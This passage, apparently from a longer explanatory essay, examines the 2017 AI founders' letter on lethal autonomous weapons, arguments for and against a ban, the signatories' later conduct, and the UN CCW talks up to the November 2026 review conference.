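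Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and regards such agreements as fragile. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors, but Crootof wrote in 2015 that no signatory had ever violated it. So an unverified ban can evidently hold when armies do not much want the weapon.

### What a violator would gain

Armies want autonomous weapons. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that they can work without a constant radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers and, if cheap enough, be treated as expendable. Turner, in *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, an article for The Spectator, also took the founders' appeal for a call for a ban, and thought it would have about as much effect as King Canute ordering back the sea. He argued that China, Russia and the United States were already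 developing such systems and would not give up a possible advantage over one another.

Turner also argued that AI has too many uses for states to ban one of them. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011, was on sale to medical companies by 2012, and then spread to law and cooking. This range of uses supports his argument less than he wanted, because chlorine also has many uses, and the ban on chemical weapons still allows people to disinfect water with it.

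Past attempts to ban or regulate weapons have a mixed record. Scharre's list of failures includes a pope's ban on crossbows in the twelfth century and the attempts to regulate submarines and aircraft in the early twentieth. His largely successful cases include landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. Armies have also held back from some weapons, such as neutron bombs and sawback bayonets, without a formal treaty.

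Crootof tried to work out what separates the successes from the failures. Combining her own historical study with one by Sean Watts, she arrived at twelve factors. A ban is more likely to hold if, for instance, the weapon is ineffective, armies can reach the same goal by other means, its effects are well understood and violations are easy to spot. Blinding lasers did well on this test, partly because armies could use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. For autonomous weapons she found only one factor clearly in favour of a ban, the energy of the campaign against them. They looked to her much more like crossbows and submarines. (Twelve factors is rather a lot for a history that, in Scharre's telling, contains about a dozen bans, so her list may explain the past better than it predicts the future.)

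In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from his 2018 book, Walsh answered that states banned chemical weapons even though they are cheap and easy to produce. Law-abiding countries also don't build chemical weapons to deter those who might use them, since they have other military, economic and diplomatic means. Scharre replies in effect that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons anyway. But Walsh (2015) argued in *Why we should ban killer robots* that even a partially effective ban would probably be worth having, because stigma keeps arms companies out of the market.

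The comparison with poison gas is weakest on what an army gives up by complying. An army without poison gas can still fight one that has it, but an army that gives up autonomous targeting may lose the use of its drones whenever the enemy jams them, a disadvantage it would face every day of a war. A state with thousands of remotely piloted drones could also break the ban quickly, perhaps with only a software update, which leaves foreign intelligence services little to notice in advance.

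### Defensive weapons

Williams worried mainly that a ban would stop countries such as Australia from developing defensive robots and leave them exposed to anyone who ignored it. Scharre shared the concern. He wrote that more than thirty countries already had weapons that defend ships, vehicles and bases automatically while a person supervises, because nobody can react fast enough to an incoming anti-tank rocket.

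This objection applies more strongly to the Campaign's demand than to the 2015 letter, which covered only offensive weapons. Walsh accepted that navies could keep their Phalanx guns. But his example of an offensive weapon was the Samsung sentry robot on the Korean border, and guarding a border is defensive in the ordinary sense of the word. Walsh seems to distinguish the two guns because the Phalanx shoots at missiles and the sentry robot shoots at people.

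The Oxford philosopher Tom Simpson also rejected that distinction. In the University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, he argued that a country facing a swarm of small armed robots would need a swarm of its own, and that whether the software looks for machines or people is "a matter of detail". He may be right about the engineering, which brings back the problem of verification, but the difference matters a great deal in law and morals. A rule against machines that target people would be clearer than a rule against "offensive" ones, and it would still allow the Phalanx and Ukraine's interceptor drones. But it would also miss a good deal. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was most likely aiming at propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered that attack.

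### Regulation, norms and timing

Few of the critics wanted to do nothing about the weapons. Simonite thought that trying to ban them outright was "probably a waste of time", but he also thought the founders' warning made sense. Crootof, who was also sceptical of a ban, wanted a new framework convention, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation. Failing that, she favoured a group of governmental experts within the CCW, preferably with members from industry and civil society. States created such a group a year later, and in 2017 the founders welcomed it and offered it their engineers' advice. On its wording alone, the letter is closer to Crootof's fallback than to the Campaign's demand for a ban.

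Walsh was impatient with critics who offered no alternative. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015), he asked them what endpoint they proposed instead. Regulation is a fair answer only if it forbids something, and then the disagreement is partly about whether to call it a ban. Scharre expected that if states outlawed some forms of autonomy, supporters of a ban would claim victory even if they had hoped for more.

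Gariepy's practical proposal would be useful under either name. He wanted auditable fail-safes to identify who authorised an attack, not to stop the weapon from firing by itself. He noted that the same records would help with semi-autonomous weapons, which armies already had. He also hoped the UN talks would produce a shared understanding that this is "simply not the way that warfare should happen", which could put pressure on governments even without a treaty. Such norms sometimes work, as one did with the neutron bomb, but they are weakest against governments that believe they are losing a war.

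In a comment published with the press release, James Harland wrote that technology had moved ahead of the law in the Cold War and again with landmines, and that this was a chance to establish a legal framework first "for a change". Armies give up less under an early ban because none of them has come to depend on the weapon, but the ban is harder to write because nobody yet knows quite what the weapon will be. When states banned blinding lasers, the weapons were understood well enough to define and were not yet in use. Autonomous weapons may never have passed through such a stage, since homing missiles and automatic guns were in service decades before anyone proposed a ban, and the newer kinds went from prototype to the front in Ukraine while diplomats were still discussing terminology.

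## What the founders and the UN did afterwards

The founders said they felt "especially responsible" and urged states to "double their efforts". Both phrases are imprecise, but they can be roughly checked against later events.

### Why a maker might owe a warning

One argument that the founders had a special responsibility rests on their technical knowledge, since people who see a danger early and can easily warn others arguably ought to do so. The early list of signatories includes the founder of LogoGrab, an Irish firm whose software found company logos in pictures. Software that finds a propane tank in a drone's camera feed is not very different, and LogoGrab's engineers could judge the difference better than most diplomats could.

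Another argument is that someone who helped make a weapon affordable seems to owe more than a bystander does. Civilian firms pay to develop components that weapon makers then buy cheaply, as Russian drone makers did with Nvidia's small computers.

The founders said they had a responsibility because others might "repurpose" their technologies for weapons, but they accepted only a duty to speak up. Knowing about the danger would have been enough to support that duty. Contributing to the danger is a reason to do more, such as vetting customers or turning down contracts.

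That excuse may be fair for most of the founders. Nearly every part of a drone has a civilian manufacturer, and it would be odd to hold Cafe X, a maker of coffee-serving robots whose founder signed the letter, responsible for what armies do with robot arms. The excuse is much weaker for a founder whose company bids for military work, because nobody is repurposing a civilian product in that case.

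### What signing committed them to

Signing the Future of Life Institute letter committed the founders to almost nothing. They offered only technical advice and did not promise to refuse any customer or limit any product. A founder who signed could still sell targeting software to an army without breaking any commitment in the letter.

Clearpath Robotics had already done more in August 2014, when it announced that it would not build armed robots that operate without a human in the loop. Gariepy signed the statement. Clearpath continued to sell robots to military researchers, and it acknowledged that it had more to lose than most companies by ruling out this work. That makes its promise more convincing than a similar one from a company with little to lose.

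Many of the founders later made a similar promise. In July 2018, at the next IJCAI conference, in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute released a pledge that Walsh publicly supported. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman signed, as did DeepMind as an organisation. Nobody checks compliance, but the pledge restricts what its signatories may do, so it is a better standard than the 2017 letter for judging their later conduct.

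In October 2022 six robot makers, including Clearpath and Open Robotics, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics had signed the 2017 letter. The 2022 promise is broader than the earlier ones in one respect, because it also rules out guns on robots that a person fires by remote control.

Stuart Russell was the signatory most visible in Geneva. During the GGE's first week in November 2017, the Campaign showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film he had helped to make, in which tiny drones hunt down students and politicians. The film was advocacy more than engineering advice, and Russell had already briefed the treaty's member states as an expert in 2015, so his involvement is poor evidence that the GGE took up the founders' offer of technical advice.

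### Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk

Google did not sign the 2017 letter, but in June 2018 it published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, whether autonomous or not. It did so after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google removed that commitment on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and another executive, James Manyika, explained the new principles in a post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

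The change allowed Google to work on weapons, which is not the same as building autonomous ones. Later that year the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each, and put Google's Gemini model on an internal platform for its staff. A clerk who summarises documents with Gemini is using military AI, but not a weapon. Hassabis can therefore say that he has kept the 2018 pledge. Still, he publicly defended removing a limit on his company's products, which is hard to reconcile with the claim to feel "especially responsible".

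Suleyman's case is less informative. He left Google in 2022 and took over Microsoft's consumer AI business in March 2024. Microsoft had sold technology to armed forces long before he arrived. In April 2025 an employee interrupted his speech at the company's fiftieth anniversary to protest against its contracts with the Israeli military, but the protest does not show that Suleyman worked on them.

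Musk has spoken most openly about where he thinks war is going. In February 2020 he told a US Air Force audience that drone warfare was the future, though he did not want it to be. He also wrote that the F-35 fighter's competitor should be a drone that a human controls remotely, with autonomy helping it to manoeuvre. This is consistent with both the letter and the pledge.

Musk's companies have since moved closer to breaking the 2018 pledge. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. Whether such software breaks the pledge depends on the order. Drones told to "fly to these coordinates and wait" are not choosing a target, but drones told to "destroy any armoured vehicle in that valley" are. The report shows that Musk's companies sought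 to work on swarms, but it does not show that they have built a weapon that selects its own targets. Still, Russell had warned about swarms in the press release for the 2017 letter, which Musk signed.

### Governments' replies and the November 2017 meeting

A copy of the letter on the Dutch government's site for official publications shows that it entered the parliamentary record. Government replies to the letter are harder to find. Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach at the UN in New York* collects what governments said about autonomous weapons that October at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The extracts from 27 countries, listed alphabetically from Algeria to Portugal, do not mention the founders.

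Several governments shared the founders' annoyance about the cancelled meeting. The Netherlands said the debate "should not suffer from more delays", Japan called the cancellation regrettable, and New Zealand blamed late payment and non-payment. The meeting was theirs, so they had their own reasons to object. Amandeep Singh Gill, the GGE's chairman, called "the participation of all stakeholders" essential, which would include companies, though he did not name any.

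The same page gives a crude measure of whether governments took more interest after the letter. By 24 October 2017, at least 34 states had raised the subject at that year's session, compared with 35, 23, 32 and 36 in the four previous years. The 2017 session had some days left, but the number of states raising the subject had clearly not surged.

The GGE met from 13 to 17 November, on dates fixed before the letter, so the meeting is not evidence that the letter worked. The group concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the CCW was an appropriate place to discuss the matter. It also said that its work should not hamper civilian research, which would have suited the founders. It did not agree on a definition or propose a treaty, but it recommended ten days of talks for 2018, the same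 number states had planned for 2017 before the money ran out.

By the end of the week, the Campaign counted 22 states in favour of a ban, three more than before. In October, Russia had called the topic "quite a premature" one and warned against any preventive prohibition.

### From principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that accountability cannot pass to a machine. At the next review conference, in December 2021, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they gave the GGE a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and states wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group needed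 all three years.

The Dutch chairman used a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between sessions. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the Campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counts the governments willing to negotiate on the basis of that text. The number rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

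The GGE adopted its final report by consensus that day. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028") gives the most detailed account of it. The GGE's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. On the published evidence, the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July would probably fit this description, since its operators chose a petrol station and the drone selected what to hit there.

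The report says states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. It also calls for safeguards against biased data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. It repeats that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine.

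The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on any prohibition. It wanted two prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second had wide support, but the final text did not include it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise found that the report understated the progress in the talks, but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

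### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Before it began, governments had three main proposals to consider. In one, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought to negotiate a protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In another, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

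The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
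| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW states to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the equivalent resolution had asked only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Support for a treaty was narrower at the conference itself, but still broad. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

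Under the consensus rule, objections still kept the states from adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. The official final document does not name the objectors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says Russia blocked the agenda, and describes how the mandate was weakened over the last night. Schialer's "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

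The details are second-hand because the bargaining was private, and Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. But the account of Russia's role is easy to believe, because Russia had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier and had opposed limits since at least 2017.

Under the mandate adopted on 21 November, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. The experts must make a recommendation on that in their 2028 report, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. They meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027. The conference estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700, close to the "few hundred thousand dollars" that Walsh complained about in 2017.

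Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, which is slightly too strong for the United States. It had asked for an expressly non-binding document and a five-year mandate, but got a two-year mandate that leaves a binding protocol possible. Either country can still block a protocol in 2028, which matters more than the timetable.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That description has some merit, because the experts'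 new mandate is for an instrument itself rather than only elements of one, as before.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, though it thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the founders' letter, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "Diplomats are very slow" and was now among those pressing for a treaty, although Brazil's unpaid dues had helped cause the cancellation of the August 2017 meeting.

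Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. Japan had made the case against this in 2024, telling the UN that effective rules need the participation of the states with the most advanced technology. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and two of Japan's neighbours, Russia and North Korea, had just voted against starting negotiations on one.
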